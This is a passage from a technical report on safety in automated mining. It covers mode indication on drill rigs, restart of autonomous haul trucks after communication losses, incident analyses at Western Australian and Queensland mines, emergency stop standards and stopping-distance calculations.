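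The most direct fix would be an interlock that holds the brakes until fleet control receives the truck's position. But a truck may need recovery because its communications have failed, and the interlock would then prevent anyone from moving it. The mine would need an override, and a rule that the road stays closed while the override is in use. Without an interlock, a light in the cab could show when the truck had started broadcasting, and the control room could keep the passing lane closed until the truck appeared on the map.

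### Maintenance on automated drill rigs

Control of drill rigs also passes between automation and people on the ground, often as part of daily maintenance. In 2024, Berger, Tiusanen and Malm of VTT, Finland's technical research centre, examined this routine in *Assessing an automated mining operation with STPA*, a study of three automated rigs and one teleoperation station at a mining pit.

In this case, the rig has to change mode as a maintenance worker approaches and again when the worker returns. The remote operator uses the teleoperation station, while the maintenance worker uses the rig's onboard controls and a control cabinet at the site, so each needs to know what the other has done.

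The team analysed six control actions and found 15 unsafe control actions and more than 40 *loss scenarios*, which describe how an unsafe command or a breakdown in control could lead to harm. Many scenarios involved interaction between people and machines. The team stressed communication between the maintenance worker and the remote operator, and the need to prevent lost connections and misunderstandings.

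*STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024) explains that the method considers the worst case and disregards existing safeguards, because they might fail when needed. Some of the 40 scenarios could already be well protected against at a real mine, and others could be very rare, so these counts are not accident rates.

The analysis found weaknesses in how the rig indicated its mode and changes of mode. Designers can easily overlook the period while the rig is switching. A light that shows "manual" as soon as someone requests manual mode is wrong until the rig has switched. If the light changes only after the switch, it is accurate, but a worker who sees no response may press the button again or assume the light is broken. With a separate signal for "changing", the worker would know to stay back.

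Berger and colleagues also identified the location of the site's control cabinet as a safety problem. If the cabinet is too close to a rig, the worker is in danger before operating any switch. If it is too far away or behind a bank of earth, the worker may not be able to see which of the three rigs has responded.

The safe distance also depends on what the rig is doing. Epiroc's *Risks and Hazards*, part of a manufacturer's manual for remotely operated machines, gives one hazard zone for *tramming* (driving the machine from place to place) and another for drilling. Both apply only to people wearing a helmet, safety glasses and hearing protection, and anyone else must stay much further away. A cabinet could therefore be outside the zone during one activity and inside it during the other, so a worker who mistook the activity would misjudge where it was safe to stand.

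The VTT team proposed clearer mode indication and a better view of the site to keep people from walking up to a rig during automatic operation. They describe their results as non-technical. This kind of analysis cannot measure how much a better light would help, but it makes the questions specific enough to test, for instance by asking maintenance workers to identify a rig's mode from the cabinet at night.

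Berger suggests narrowing an STPA by excluding special operations such as maintenance, restarts and shutdowns, or by analysing them separately. This is a reasonable way to keep a study manageable, but a mine that never does the separate analysis will miss many of the transfers in which a person is standing beside the machine.

### One game controller, three sets of commands

In STPA, a *process model* is a controller's representation of the current state of what it controls. A person's process model is a mental model, which feedback keeps up to date. If that model contains the wrong mode, the person can make a mode error, and an action that seems sensible and is carried out correctly may still have a dangerous result.

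Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a drill console on which this could easily happen. The remote operator has several camera views and a copy of the cab's displays, but uses a wireless Xbox controller instead of the cab's levers. The controller has a drill mode, a setup mode and a propel mode for moving the rig along the ground, and the same controls cause different actions in each.

The remote operator has control authority in all three of these modes, and the mode determines what the operator's commands do. For example, if one stick moved the mast in setup mode and the tracks in propel mode, an operator who forgot to change mode could drive the rig while trying to adjust the mast.

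The stick feels the same in every mode, so the operator cannot tell by touch which mode is active. Checking the mode on a screen means looking away from the cameras, and people are least likely to do that when the work is demanding. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues therefore recommend making the current mode obvious and suggest using sound, which does not depend on where the operator is looking. On a console that serves several rigs, the sound would also have to identify the rig. Operators might stop noticing a tone that played all day, so a short sound at each mode change, followed by a different quiet tone for each mode, might work better than a constant alarm.

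The direction of the controls may also confuse operators. On the controller examined, the operator pushes up to hoist, to raise the jacks in drill mode and to swing the deck up in setup mode, but raising the mast in setup mode appears to need the opposite movement. An operator who has learned to push up to raise things could lower the mast by mistake. The designers could reverse that one control, but a wireless controller can also turn in the operator's hands, making it harder to tell which direction is "up".

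Other drill workstations avoid some of this. One, which serves three rigs, has a replica of the cab's controls, and others have joysticks. Separate levers for each function take up more room than a game controller, but the operator can tell what each one does from its position. The operator could still move the right lever for the wrong rig.

Better mode indication reduces mistakes, and interlocks can limit their consequences. An interlock that stopped a rig from propelling while its drill was in the ground would protect it from one of the worst errors, even if the operator had the mode wrong. The truck that braked when nobody took the wheel would be another example.

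### Returning the machine to the fleet

The Department of Mines and Petroleum asks mines to consider procedures for "checking, clearing and acknowledging" changes between autonomous operation and other modes. When a truck returns to autonomous operation, these steps take at least two people, one beside the truck and one in the control room.

Selecting autonomous mode and releasing the truck need to be separate actions. Otherwise, turning the switch could set the truck moving while the driver is still in the cab or on the ladder. Volvo's quarry haulers had a standby state for a similar purpose.

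The person who releases the truck usually cannot see it directly. The Department lists restarting an autonomous vehicle remotely, without enough awareness of its surroundings, among the risks that mines should consider. The control room operator's map shows the truck and the crew's vehicle, but not a technician who has gone back for a torch. Only the people on the ground can check that everyone is clear, so a safe release depends on the quality of their report.

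Participants in the Queensland workshop identified several ways that reporting people clear of a truck can go wrong. One person's approval is enough to restart a truck, even if several people are working in the area. The control room may receive conflicting messages from two crews. When several trucks have stopped, the operator may restart the wrong one. For example, the crew at truck 14 may correctly report that they are clear, but the operator then releases truck 12 without a report from the people beside it.

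Giving each crew its own lock solves part of this problem, because the truck cannot move until every crew has removed its lock. One person's "all clear" is then not enough to release the truck. People must still remember to set the locks and stay inside the area the locks cover. Naming the truck and each person in the radio report would help to catch mistakes in either.

Busy radio channels make a careful exchange harder. Workshop participants suggested using a message or a button for routine acknowledgements, and showing crews how many callers were waiting for the control room operator. A button would shorten the queue, but people might press it without checking, so it suits a request for information better than the final release of a truck.

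The truck's own sensors are a poor substitute for the ground check. According to the workshop, a truck coming out of exception mode in most cases moves some distance before its system recognises obstacles again, and someone standing close in front may be within that distance. WorkSafe WA reports that in the 2019 near miss, the trucks did not detect a person about to board.

The mining law in force when the Department wrote its code required mines to report a truck that started without the "all clear", but not one that failed to start. This distinction was sensible because a truck that moves too soon can kill someone, whereas a truck that stays still reduces production.

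Even with nobody nearby, the truck may resume a task that no longer makes sense. AMSJ's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks* reports that the trucks in the near miss reverted to their last command when the system released them. Australia's Mining Monthly reported that when communications returned, a truck in Queensland resumed reversing towards its loading position and hit an excavator.

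Keeping the truck's last task is useful after a stop of a few seconds, but is more likely to cause trouble after someone has driven the truck to a workshop and back. The truck is then in a different place, the excavator may have moved and the route may have closed. A safer design would delete the old task when a person takes over and require a new one before release. This would add work for an already busy control room, though fleet control could propose the new task for the operator to check.

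The map can be out of date for the same reason. One example from the workshop was a bank of earth or a lighting tower near the truck that is missing from the virtual mine. A recovery crew may have created the difference by pushing up a bank to protect the stopped truck or parking a light beside it. Someone should compare the map with the ground before release, and the driver who has just parked the truck is well placed to do it.

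The truck may also have changed. The Department of Mines and Petroleum calls for calibration and testing after repairs, after component upgrades and when a truck returns to autonomous service, with the tests done in designated areas. A new sensor that points a few degrees off could matter a great deal once the automation relies on it, even if it made no difference to a person driving from the cab.

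If the crew have not set the truck up correctly when returning it to autonomy, it may start but fail to enter autonomous mode. The truck then stays where it is, and somebody has to lock the area again and climb back up the ladder.

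## Automatic stops and restarts after lost communications

A driverless truck sometimes stops because another vehicle has lost its wireless link. It may then drive off again without anyone telling it to, as the two trucks did in the Western Australian boarding near miss.

### How a machine detects a lost link

A machine can't receive a warning over a link that has failed, so the two ends of the link exchange a *heartbeat*, a regular signal like the one between the stations on the Gothenburg ferry. Each signal that arrives restarts a timer. If the timer runs out before the next one arrives, the machine treats the link as lost.

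VALU3S, a European research project that covered remotely driven cars, set a safety requirement (*Vehicle*) that the connection must close if no heartbeat signal arrives for half a second. Komatsu's haulage system applies the same principle inside the truck. Cook, an executive at Komatsu's software company Modular, told Coal Age (2018) that the system checks for data from the truck's sensors at least once a second and slows the truck if confirmation is missing.

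A shorter timer makes a truck brake sooner after it loses communication. At 40 km/h, the truck travels almost six metres before braking with a half-second timer, and 11 metres with a one-second timer. But radio links also drop out briefly in normal use. In tests in a university building, *TARMM* (2026) recorded a burst of lost data just after a moving device switched from one 5G cell to the next, followed by a quick return to normal. Haul trucks also switch cells, and a timer shorter than that gap would stop them at every cell boundary.

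When the truck loses its link, it can no longer be assigned more road by fleet control or receive the positions of staffed vehicles, so the obvious response is to stop. The Department of Mines and Petroleum expects driverless operations to be at least as safe as staffed ones even when communications fail, and wants a system with a failed element to shut down to a safe condition.

A truck with a working link may also have to stop because another vehicle has lost its connection. According to Equipment World's *How Komatsu’s autonomous haul trucks work* (2018), Komatsu's system surrounds every machine, staffed or driverless, with a digital "safety envelope" and reacts when two envelopes cross. If a light vehicle drops off the network, fleet control no longer has its current position and has to keep trucks away from anywhere the vehicle might be. A truck held back for this reason looks the same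 as one that has lost its own link.

### Stopped, but still under software control

In exception mode, the automation keeps control authority, so anyone who removes the cause of the stop sets the truck moving, even unintentionally. A suspended truck stays stopped even after the cause is gone.

Caterpillar's handheld stop device requires even more steps before a stopped truck can move again. Under the company's instructions, *Autonomous Stop (A-Stop) System for Autonomous Hauling* (2012), a truck records which devices have stopped it and waits until each has sent a "clear" signal. Someone must then assign it a new task through MineStar, Caterpillar's fleet control system, because the truck does not return to its old one.

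Ordinary traffic rules are hard to apply to a truck in exception mode. WorkSafe WA (2026), in its code of practice on mine traffic, recommends a rule that pedestrians should never approach operating equipment, along with positive communication between pedestrians and machines. A person on foot can call the driver of a staffed truck and wait for an answer, but a truck in exception mode has no driver. It also looks parked while it is still operating, so the rule against approaching protects people only if they know which state the truck is in.

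### The near miss of December 2019

DMIRS published its account of the Western Australian near miss in May 2021. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues match it to an incident summary dated 29 December 2019.

1. A trailer that provided wireless coverage for the trucks failed, and coverage in the area shrank.
2. Light vehicles nearby lost their link. Two driverless trucks stopped in exception mode, held back by the safety bubble that the system had projected.
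3. Staff believed that the outage had cut off the trucks as well as the staffed vehicles. The mine sent two operators to recover the trucks manually.
4. Since the trucks supposedly could not resume, staff received instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area.
5. The operators walked up to the trucks to board them. Nobody had suspended the trucks, and neither operator checked the lights that showed their mode.
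6. Someone deactivated the last vehicle that had lost its link, which removed the bubble.
7. Both trucks returned to their last command, sounded two blasts of the horn and drove forward.
8. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other moved aside as the second truck drove past.

Although nobody in this sequence ordered a truck to start, deactivating the last vehicle released two haul trucks. The person who deactivated it apparently thought the action was unrelated to the trucks.

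The earlier summary, which Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reprint, differs from DMIRS's later version on the final seconds. In the earlier summary, the first operator was already entering the cab when the truck moved, then applied the brake and switched to manual. The horn appears only in connection with the second truck. In the later version, both operators reacted to the horn. If the earlier summary is right, the horn did less to protect the operator on the ladder than the later version suggests.

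### The belief that the trucks were cut off

The trucks had never lost communication. They had stopped because other vehicles had.

It was easy to assume that the two trucks had lost communication, because a trailer had failed, both trucks had stopped, and the mine had had communication problems before. DMIRS thinks those earlier problems may have desensitised the operators to the danger. Even the first public summary opened with this mistake, which was corrected almost 17 months after the event.

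The trucks were connected, and only the light vehicles were holding them. Deactivating the light vehicles seemed harmless because of a mistaken belief that the trucks could not receive anything and so could not respond. In STPA terms, "deactivate vehicle" was an unsafe control action that came from a wrong process model. The command would have been safe if somebody had first suspended the trucks.

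The staff also wrongly assumed that a truck without communications would stay stopped. This would have been dangerous even if the trucks really had been cut off. A technician might have restored the link at any moment by restarting the trailer, and a truck that resumes when its link returns would then have driven off with someone on the ladder.

The control room may have had the information to correct the first mistake, because trucks with a working link should still have been reporting to fleet control with the status "exception" rather than "disconnected". But a light vehicle that had dropped off the network could not have received up-to-date information about the trucks, so the screens were least reliable in the area where the crew had to work.

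DMIRS also lists as a contributory cause that staff could override functions the designers intended as critical safety controls. It does not name the functions. The bubble is the most likely candidate, because deactivating a vehicle removed its bubble without checking whether anyone was near the trucks the bubble was keeping stopped.

### The collision at Goonyella

In August 2023, communications failed on an autonomous haulage circuit at a Queensland coal mine. The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023) reports that an excavator operator lowered the bucket to the ground and got out of the cab. A truck was already in position to be loaded. The operator was returning to the cab when communications came back and the truck began to reverse towards the excavator. The operator could not move the boom out of the way in time, and the truck damaged a hydraulic cylinder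 on the excavator's arm. Nobody was hurt.

The inspectorate did not name the mine, but *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, identified it as Goonyella, a BHP Mitsubishi Alliance mine, and the truck as a Caterpillar. The magazine knew of no earlier collision between an autonomous truck and an excavator in Australia. It also suggested that an excavator, usually the largest machine in the pit, can withstand a collision. That gives some protection to an operator in the cab, but none to one walking towards the excavator.

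Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines, Jacques le Roux, told the magazine that the incident involved no equipment defects. Jason Hill, a safety representative for the Mining and Energy Union, called it "a failure in safety systems". Both can be right if every component met its specification but the specification allowed a truck to reverse towards a person on foot.

The inspectorate focuses its questions to other mines on the restart. It asks what the start-up procedure is after an outage, whether an alarm sounds first, and whether anyone has to speak to the operators on the circuit before the trucks move. It also asks what rules apply when someone leaves a heavy machine during an outage, and whether an excavator could detect that its operator is not in the seat.

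### The collision at Christmas Creek

On the night of 11 February 2019, a slow-moving driverless truck hit a parked one at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine in Western Australia. Fortescue said that no people or staffed vehicles were involved and that nobody had been at risk. Its chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said the collision was "not the result of any failure of the autonomous system", according to Burton of Reuters.

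The detail about communications comes from a newspaper, The West Australian, which Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote. In the newspaper's account, the truck stopped when it lost its link while reversing. When the Wi-Fi returned, the truck's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, detected a parked truck behind it, and the truck stayed still. It then reversed into the parked truck.

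This account is less well supported than the other two. Burton notes that the newspaper cited no sources for its report that the truck had backed into the other, and Fortescue declined to comment on it directly. Two trade press articles also linked the crash to the network, though neither is clearly independent of the newspaper. *Not so autonomous* attributed the crash to a Wi-Fi outage, and AMSJ's *Autonomous truck incident FMG* suggested that a wireless mesh, in which radios relay one another's traffic, could be at fault.

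Gaines made the statement within days of the collision, before the company had finished its investigation. The statement's accuracy also depends on what "the autonomous system" includes. If the term covers only the truck's driving software, and the software did what its designers intended, the statement could be accurate without explaining the collision. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues are not persuaded and conclude that some kind of failure occurred, involving a Wi-Fi error between the truck and the control room. They also point out that an occupied light vehicle could have been behind the truck.

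Their objection is strong. A network that a truck relies on for clearance to move is part of the truck's control system, even if the two are separate on the organisation chart or in the supply contract. If the newspaper was right about the lidar, the truck drove into something its own sensors had already detected.

### Is automatic resumption to blame?

The three events differ considerably in how strongly they support the obvious lesson that a truck should never restart by itself after an outage.

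| | Western Australian near miss, December 2019 | Goonyella, August 2023 | Christmas Creek, February 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the truck stopped | Other vehicles nearby had lost their link | Communications failed on the circuit | It reportedly lost its link while reversing |
| What released it | Someone deactivated the last disconnected vehicle | The link returned; no account mentions a person's release | Unclear; it reportedly stayed still at first after the link returned |
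| Who thought they were safe, and why | Two operators and those directing them, who believed the trucks were cut off and could not resume | The excavator operator, presumably because the trucks had stopped | Nobody was nearby; the company said there had been no risk to people |
| Result | No injury | Damaged excavator | Contact between two trucks |

The explanation fits the near miss well. If the trucks had needed a person's release to restart, they would have stayed stopped when the bubble was removed. The control room had no reason to release them, since it had just sent people to drive them away. But the mine already had a way to prevent an automatic restart, by suspending the trucks. Nobody did so, and because the trucks resumed automatically, that omission led to a near miss.

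Automatic restarting was probably part of the cause at Goonyella. The truck moved when communications returned, and neither the inspectorate nor the magazine mentions anyone ordering it to. Hill did refer to a "system reset", which could mean that somebody restarted something. Requiring a person to release the truck would have helped only if that person had first called the excavator to find out where its operator was. A controller who saw a healthy link, a truck in position and an excavator on the map might well have released the truck.

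Christmas Creek fits the explanation worst. If the newspaper's account is correct, the truck detected an obstacle and held instead of simply carrying on when the link came back. Something then released it, perhaps a software fault or a person who remotely cleared the obstacle, believing it to be false. The idea that a person cleared it is speculation, but Pascoe and colleagues found that controllers do clear detected objects as part of their job. If a person did release the truck, a rule that only people may do so would have made no difference.

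There are also good reasons to let a machine resume automatically, and designers still build this into new equipment. In *Underground Multi-robot Systems at Work* (2025), researchers tested a robot arm that sets a second robot in place, and switched off the Wi-Fi partway through. The second robot went on with its task, waited for the network, and sent the trigger for the next step as soon as the connection returned. This keeps the work in order without a supervisor, but a motionless machine may start because a connection has returned, which nobody beside it can see.

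Most holds on a haul road probably last seconds and end with nobody near the truck. Long holds are dangerous because people respond to them by driving out to the truck, getting down from their own machines or tidying up the system. The longer a truck stands still, the more likely it is that someone is close to it, and the more it looks as if it has finished moving.

### Recent cases

Later public reports describe similar encounters, though none of the following mentions a restored link. An incident at the Escondida copper mine in Chile in August 2025 involved an autonomous truck and a mechanical shovel. It occurred less than a month after BHP announced that it had fully automated 33 trucks and eight drills in one part of the mine. *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents* quotes BHP as saying that no people were exposed and that its internal investigation was continuing.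 Patricio Tapia, the union's head, objected that workers still maintain the roads there. The Goonyella incident also involved a shovel, but without a reported cause for the Escondida incident, the resemblance is only superficial.

The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025) records that a lubrication worker boarded an autonomous haul truck "without the required protection" in the last full week of December 2025, but gives almost no other detail. The phrase may mean that the truck had not been isolated. If so, the worker made the same omission as the Western Australian crew had six years earlier, but this truck did not move.

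The province's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2026) for the week ending 1 March records two loaded autonomous trucks that slid, one of them into the oncoming lane. Both lost traction, so a different restart rule would not have helped.

### Remedies and their costs

Requiring a person to restart every truck would have prevented the 2019 near miss, but it would add work for the control room. If a controller had 25 trucks and each went into a brief hold twice an hour, the controller would have to make 50 releases an hour. At 20 seconds each, these would take nearly 17 minutes, and the controller would be likely to start releasing trucks without looking. If a network failure stopped the whole fleet, and checking and releasing each truck took one minute, the last truck would wait 25 minutes and the mine would lose more than five truck-hours in total.

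A time limit would avoid most of this. A truck could resume by itself after a hold of, say, less than a minute, and suspend itself after anything longer. The timer would be aboard the truck, so it would work without a link. In 2019, the mine had to send the operators out to the trucks, which probably took far longer than a minute, so both trucks would have been suspended by the time the operators arrived. The rule would be weaker near an excavator, where an operator can get from the seat to the ground quite quickly. There, fleet control could require the excavator operator's confirmation after any loss of communications, however short, but this would give the operator another task and keep the truck waiting during every meal break.

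Isolating the truck before anyone approaches it interrupts production less, because it applies only when people are going there anyway. The NSW Resources Regulator tells mines to cover approach, isolation and mode selection in their risk assessments. During an outage, the control room cannot suspend a truck it cannot reach, and if it sends the command anyway, it cannot tell whether the truck received it, so the crew need a way to isolate the truck on the spot.

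Caterpillar's handheld device can stop a truck even when MineStar cannot communicate with it, because the device uses a separate radio signal. If the truck at Goonyella had this system in working order, and the excavator operator had pressed the button before getting out, the truck should have stayed still when the network returned and waited for a new task. However, the device stops every autonomous truck within about 300 metres, so using it every time someone left a cab would halt much of the loading area. Whoever pressed the button would also have to remember to clear the stop.

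Backup networks make outages rarer. DMIRS named limited redundancy as a contributory cause in 2019. Suppose a mine's only network is down 1% of the time, or about seven hours a month. If the mine added a second, equally reliable and fully independent network, both would be down at once for about four minutes a month. In practice, the two often share a mast, a trailer or a power supply. If one outage in ten takes out both, the mine would have no network for about 43 minutes a month.

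Using different types of radio makes shared failures less likely. In road tests, *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) found that 5G gave steadier coverage across the area, while short-range radio lost little data near its roadside units but had limited reach beyond them. The results favour combining the two. The trucks that Equipment World describes already carried antennas for both Wi-Fi and LTE, a mobile phone standard. But better equipment on the trucks alone would not have prevented the 2019 near miss, because the trucks never lost their link. The light vehicles needed a backup link, and a mine has many of them, including contractors' vehicles that come and go.

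Sensors could also detect the person. A switch on the ladder's bottom step could hold the brakes on. This would be fairly simple, though mud or a damaged step could immobilise the truck until a technician arrived. It would protect someone climbing the ladder, but not someone walking past the front wheels. With the seat sensor that the Queensland inspectorate raises, the excavator would have to report an empty seat over the network that had just failed. Fleet control would therefore need to treat a missing report as an empty seat and hold the truck until it received a report that the seat was occupied. Wedging the switch to avoid delays would defeat it.

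A louder or longer warning costs less. In 2019, the horn gave at least one operator time to step aside. A person walking at a normal pace needs about six seconds to cross in front of a truck eight metres wide, so the truck should wait at least that long after the first blast before moving. Someone on the ladder needs longer and may only be able to climb up.

Tele-remote recovery, which DMIRS suggested after the near miss, might have worked in 2019 because the trucks were still connected. In a real loss of communications it would fail, because the lost connection that stopped the truck would also prevent remote control. Having the truck follow another vehicle could work inside a dead zone, because it needs only a short-range link between the two. Both vehicles would still need equipment, a driver would have to be close to the truck, and someone would have to confirm that the truck was now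 following that driver and had dropped its last command.

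## Emergency stops, proximity stops and overrides

An emergency stop lasts until a person resets it, unlike a hold in exception mode. It is an unusual kind of transfer because it takes control authority from whoever is driving, whether a person in the cab, a remote operator or the automation, and gives nobody else the right to drive. The person authorized to reset the stop decides when driving can begin again.

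### Stopping, resetting and restarting

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, using one control position must disable the others, except for their stop controls. The emergency stop also takes priority over the selected mode. A technician who isn't authorized to drive a truck can therefore still stop it and prevent anyone else from driving it.

*Safety of machinery* (2015), the emergency stop standard of the International Organization for Standardization, sets the general rules. A single human action must be able to trigger the stop at any time and in any mode. While the stop lasts, start commands must have no effect. A person must then reset it deliberately, and the reset must not itself restart movement. Otherwise, someone who released a stop button beside a truck's front wheel could set the truck moving.

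The standard allows two categories of emergency stop. Category 0 immediately cuts the power to the parts that move the machine. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop with the power on, then cuts the power. Cutting the power may be enough for a conveyor, but a loaded truck on a ramp will keep rolling unless its brakes come on when the power goes off. Category 1 keeps power available for the truck's steering and gradual braking, but it relies on the electronics that manage the braking. The EU regulation exempts the travel of mobile machines from its general rules on stopping and has separate requirements for brakes.

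ISO does not accept an emergency stop as protection against an unexpected start. Pressing the button is not enough to make a truck safe to board, because a colleague might reset it and restart the truck without knowing that someone was on the ladder. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), the first edition of ISO 17757, requires autonomous machines to have an indicator for an *approach mode*, in which the machine will not move unless someone aboard acts. A 2019 edition has replaced the 2017 one.

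### Where the stop controls are

| Stop | What it stops | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| On the machine | That machine | Someone within reach of the button |
| At the console | The machine or machines connected to the console | A working console and network |
| On a portable device | Autonomous machines within range | A charged device, a radio signal and someone carrying it |
| Across the fleet | Every autonomous machine under the supervisor's control | A working supervisor system and network |

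A stop button on the machine depends on the least equipment, but nobody on the ground should be close enough to a moving driverless truck to press it, so it is more useful to a check driver in the cab. The first edition of ISO 17757 therefore requires a way to stop every autonomous machine from a safe distance. A remote supervisor's system must have an "all-stop" for all the machines under that person's control. A separate portable stop is required only where the risk assessment shows a need. After either kind of stop, a person has to act before a machine can move again.

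The emergency stop standard defines a device's *span of control* as the machinery it stops, and requires this span to be clear to the user. On a production line, a sign beside the button can show it. The span of a portable radio device moves with the person carrying it and, like a field crew's locked area, has no visible boundary. Someone just outside the range could press the button and fail to stop an approaching truck.

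ISO also wants people to be able to press an emergency stop without weighing the consequences. But a worker who expects to argue with the control room about stopping several trucks is likely to hesitate.

Construction sites have the added problem that their machines may come from several manufacturers. If three makes of machine each needed their own stop device, a worker would have to carry all three and choose the right one in an emergency. ForConstructionPros' *Rethinking Construction Safety in the Age of Robotics and Physical AI*, an opinion piece from the supplier side of the industry, calls for wearable wireless stops and a safety system that works across all makes. Suppliers have a commercial interest in this.

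### Stopping distance

A truck keeps moving at full speed until its brakes act, and then slows down. Its total stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the rate at which it slows. The following inputs are illustrative and do not describe any particular truck. At 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), with a delay of two seconds and braking of 2.9 m/s², the truck travels 22.2 metres before the brakes act and 21.3 metres afterwards, or about 43 metres in all. If a wet road reduces the braking to 1.5 m/s², the total is about 63 metres.

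On the dry road, the truck covers half its stopping distance before it starts to slow. Cutting the delay by one second would save 11 metres on any surface. The first edition of ISO 17757 recommends that suppliers state the expected and maximum delay between a stop command and the start of braking. A mine would also have to add the time a person takes to notice the danger and find the button.

Slopes affect stopping distance even more. On a ramp descending at seven degrees, gravity cancels about 1.2 m/s² of the braking deceleration. The same truck would need about 59 metres to stop on a dry ramp and nearly 230 on a wet one. At 20 km/h, it would need about 63 metres on the wet ramp.

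Burgess-Limerick and colleagues' collection of Western Australian incidents includes one from August 2014 in which an autonomous truck travelling at about 40 km/h detected a water cart in its path but could not stop in time and hit it. The regulator listed the truck's speed and response time among the direct causes. In two other incidents, automatic stops worked but left the truck and a light vehicle five to ten metres apart in one case and only about four metres apart in the other, a distance a truck travelling at 40 km/h covers in just over a third of a second.

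### When hard braking makes a truck slide

The formula assumes that the tyres keep their grip, which hard braking can take away. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reprint several cases.

In February 2016, an autonomous truck slid on a freshly watered road near an excavator. It left its lane, corrected its path and stayed in the lane for about 45 metres. When it crossed the edge again, the system triggered a stop. The truck braked heavily, slid another 20 metres and stopped about four metres outside its planned lane.

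In July 2017, an empty truck lost traction at 47 km/h on a seven-degree ramp that was probably overwatered. It braked moderately and slowed to 9 km/h while staying in its lane. It then left its programmed path, which triggered critical braking, and slid sideways into a windrow. The event lasted nine seconds, with critical braking in the last four. If the truck was still moving at about 9 km/h when critical braking began, it slowed at roughly 2.1 m/s² under moderate braking but only about 0.6 m/s² under critical braking. The ground may have been worse near the end, so this comparison does not prove that the harder braking caused the slide.

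In March 2016, another truck was already braking for a water cart when its wheels locked and the two vehicles made contact. In May 2018, a truck slid on a wet ramp, turned about 90 degrees, reached dry ground and rolled onto its side. The summary of the rollover does not mention braking, so this incident is weaker evidence about stops.

The engineers who examined the July 2017 data concluded that the truck had operated as designed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues argue, however, that emergency braking may not be the best response for a truck that is already sliding. Their case is good, at least when a lane departure triggers the braking and nobody is in front of the truck, because easing the brakes could let the tyres grip and the truck steer again.

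The truck could still accept every stop command immediately but adjust the braking to the available grip. ISO's emergency stop standard requires that a stop not create additional hazards, and it lets designers choose the rate of slowing. The truck would then need a reliable way to measure grip, because a faulty measurement could lengthen a stop on a dry road with someone ahead.

### The layers at Wilpinjong

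After the collision between a dozer and an excavator at Wilpinjong, the mine fitted the excavator with a proximity system and an autonomous stop system. According to the NSW Resources Regulator, the proximity system tracks both machines by satellite positioning. It alerts people when a dozer comes within 25 metres of the excavator's centre of rotation, and stops the dozer at 20 metres. It also stops a dozer if the excavator enters the slot where the dozer is working. The system operates in both remote-control and semi-autonomous modes, so it can take control from the supervisor as well as from the automation.

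The autonomous stop system lets anyone with a portable device stop every semi-autonomous dozer within 400 metres, for any reason. Everyone who enters the area must carry a device and sign it in and out. At the time of the collision, the area measured about 330 metres from corner to corner, so pressing a device anywhere inside it would have stopped all the dozers, and the worker would not have needed to know which one was dangerous.

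| Layer | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Alert at 25 metres | Someone notices it and has time to act |
| Stop at 20 metres | Both positions are correct, the stop command arrives and the dozer has room to stop |
| Stop when the excavator enters an active slot | The slot on the map matches the ground where the dozer is working |
| Portable stop | Someone sees the danger and can reach a working device |

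The alert gives very little time, because a dozer reversing at 7 km/h covers the five metres between the two boundaries in 2.6 seconds. A supervisor diagnosing a fault on another dozer would probably not react that quickly, so the alert is likely to be more useful to the excavator operator.

The stop at 20 metres looks more dependable. With a one-second delay and braking of 1 m/s², the dozer would need about four metres to stop, leaving it about 16 metres from the excavator's centre. But if the excavator's arm were stretched 14 metres towards the dozer, the gap would be only about two metres. These figures are illustrative, and the real gap also depends on which part of the dozer the system measures from. If it measures from an antenna on the roof, the back of the dozer is several metres closer.

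The proximity system also depends on the excavator's equipment, and the excavator's older tracking unit was not working on the day of the collision. The mine has added the proximity system to its new checklist, so a unit that is broken before work starts should be caught, but one that fails during the shift would not be. The regulator does not explain what the dozers do if the excavator's signal disappears. If they kept working as if no excavator were there, the system would fail in the same situation that caused the collision.

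The portable device would probably not have prevented the first impact in 2019, because the excavator was facing away from the dozer. It might have shortened the 14 seconds between that impact and the dozer stopping.

According to the regulator, the mine no longer needs windrows inside the avoidance zone, and the two electronic systems are now its primary control for keeping dozers and staffed machines apart. The proximity stop can reasonably serve as a main safeguard because nobody has to press anything. The portable emergency stop should not, since both ISO and the EU regulation treat emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards. Windrows have faults, but they stay in place when a positioning system fails. The mine's two-slot separation rule still helps, provided people know which slots are active.

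### The 30-second override

A dozer that has stopped inside the 20-metre boundary cannot drive while the stop is active, even away from the excavator. The proximity system therefore has an override that gives someone 30 seconds to recover the dozer by remote control.

The override brings back the collision risk while the two machines are already close together. At 7 km/h, a dozer could travel 58 metres in 30 seconds, and it would cover the 20 metres to the excavator's centre in about ten seconds. The supervisor has to choose the right direction using the dozer's cameras. The excavator operator may have seen the dozer stop and may assume it will stay there.

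The EU regulation is a useful comparison, although it does not apply to mines in New South Wales. If a machine must run with a protective device disabled, the selector must lock out all other modes and allow hazardous movements only while someone holds down a control. It must also restrict operation to reduced-risk conditions and prevent anyone from starting a hazardous movement by triggering a sensor. If these conditions cannot all be met, other measures must make the working area safe.

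A 30-second timer limits how long the risk lasts, but it gives less protection than a control that stops the dozer when the supervisor lets go. A speed limit of 1 km/h would also help, because the dozer could then move only about eight metres before the override ended. The regulator's description does not mention such a control or a speed limit. The portable stop should still work during the override, because the override applies only to the proximity stop.

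If the excavator could move, moving it away first would avoid the need for an override. If it could not, the supervisor could call the excavator's operator before driving the dozer. The mine could also log every override, since frequent overrides would suggest that the boundary was in the wrong place or that people were using them to keep production going.

### Remote controls that jammed

*Uncontrolled movement of remote-controlled mining equipment* (Resources Safety & Health Queensland, December 2023) warned of several recent incidents in underground coal mines in which machines briefly kept running when their operators commanded them to stop. Dirt had entered the handheld remote controls and jammed their actuators (the parts the operator moves) in the operating position.

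The regulator told mines to withdraw any controller with damaged seals, even if it passed its function test. A lever can spring back normally at the start of a shift and jam later as more dirt gets in.

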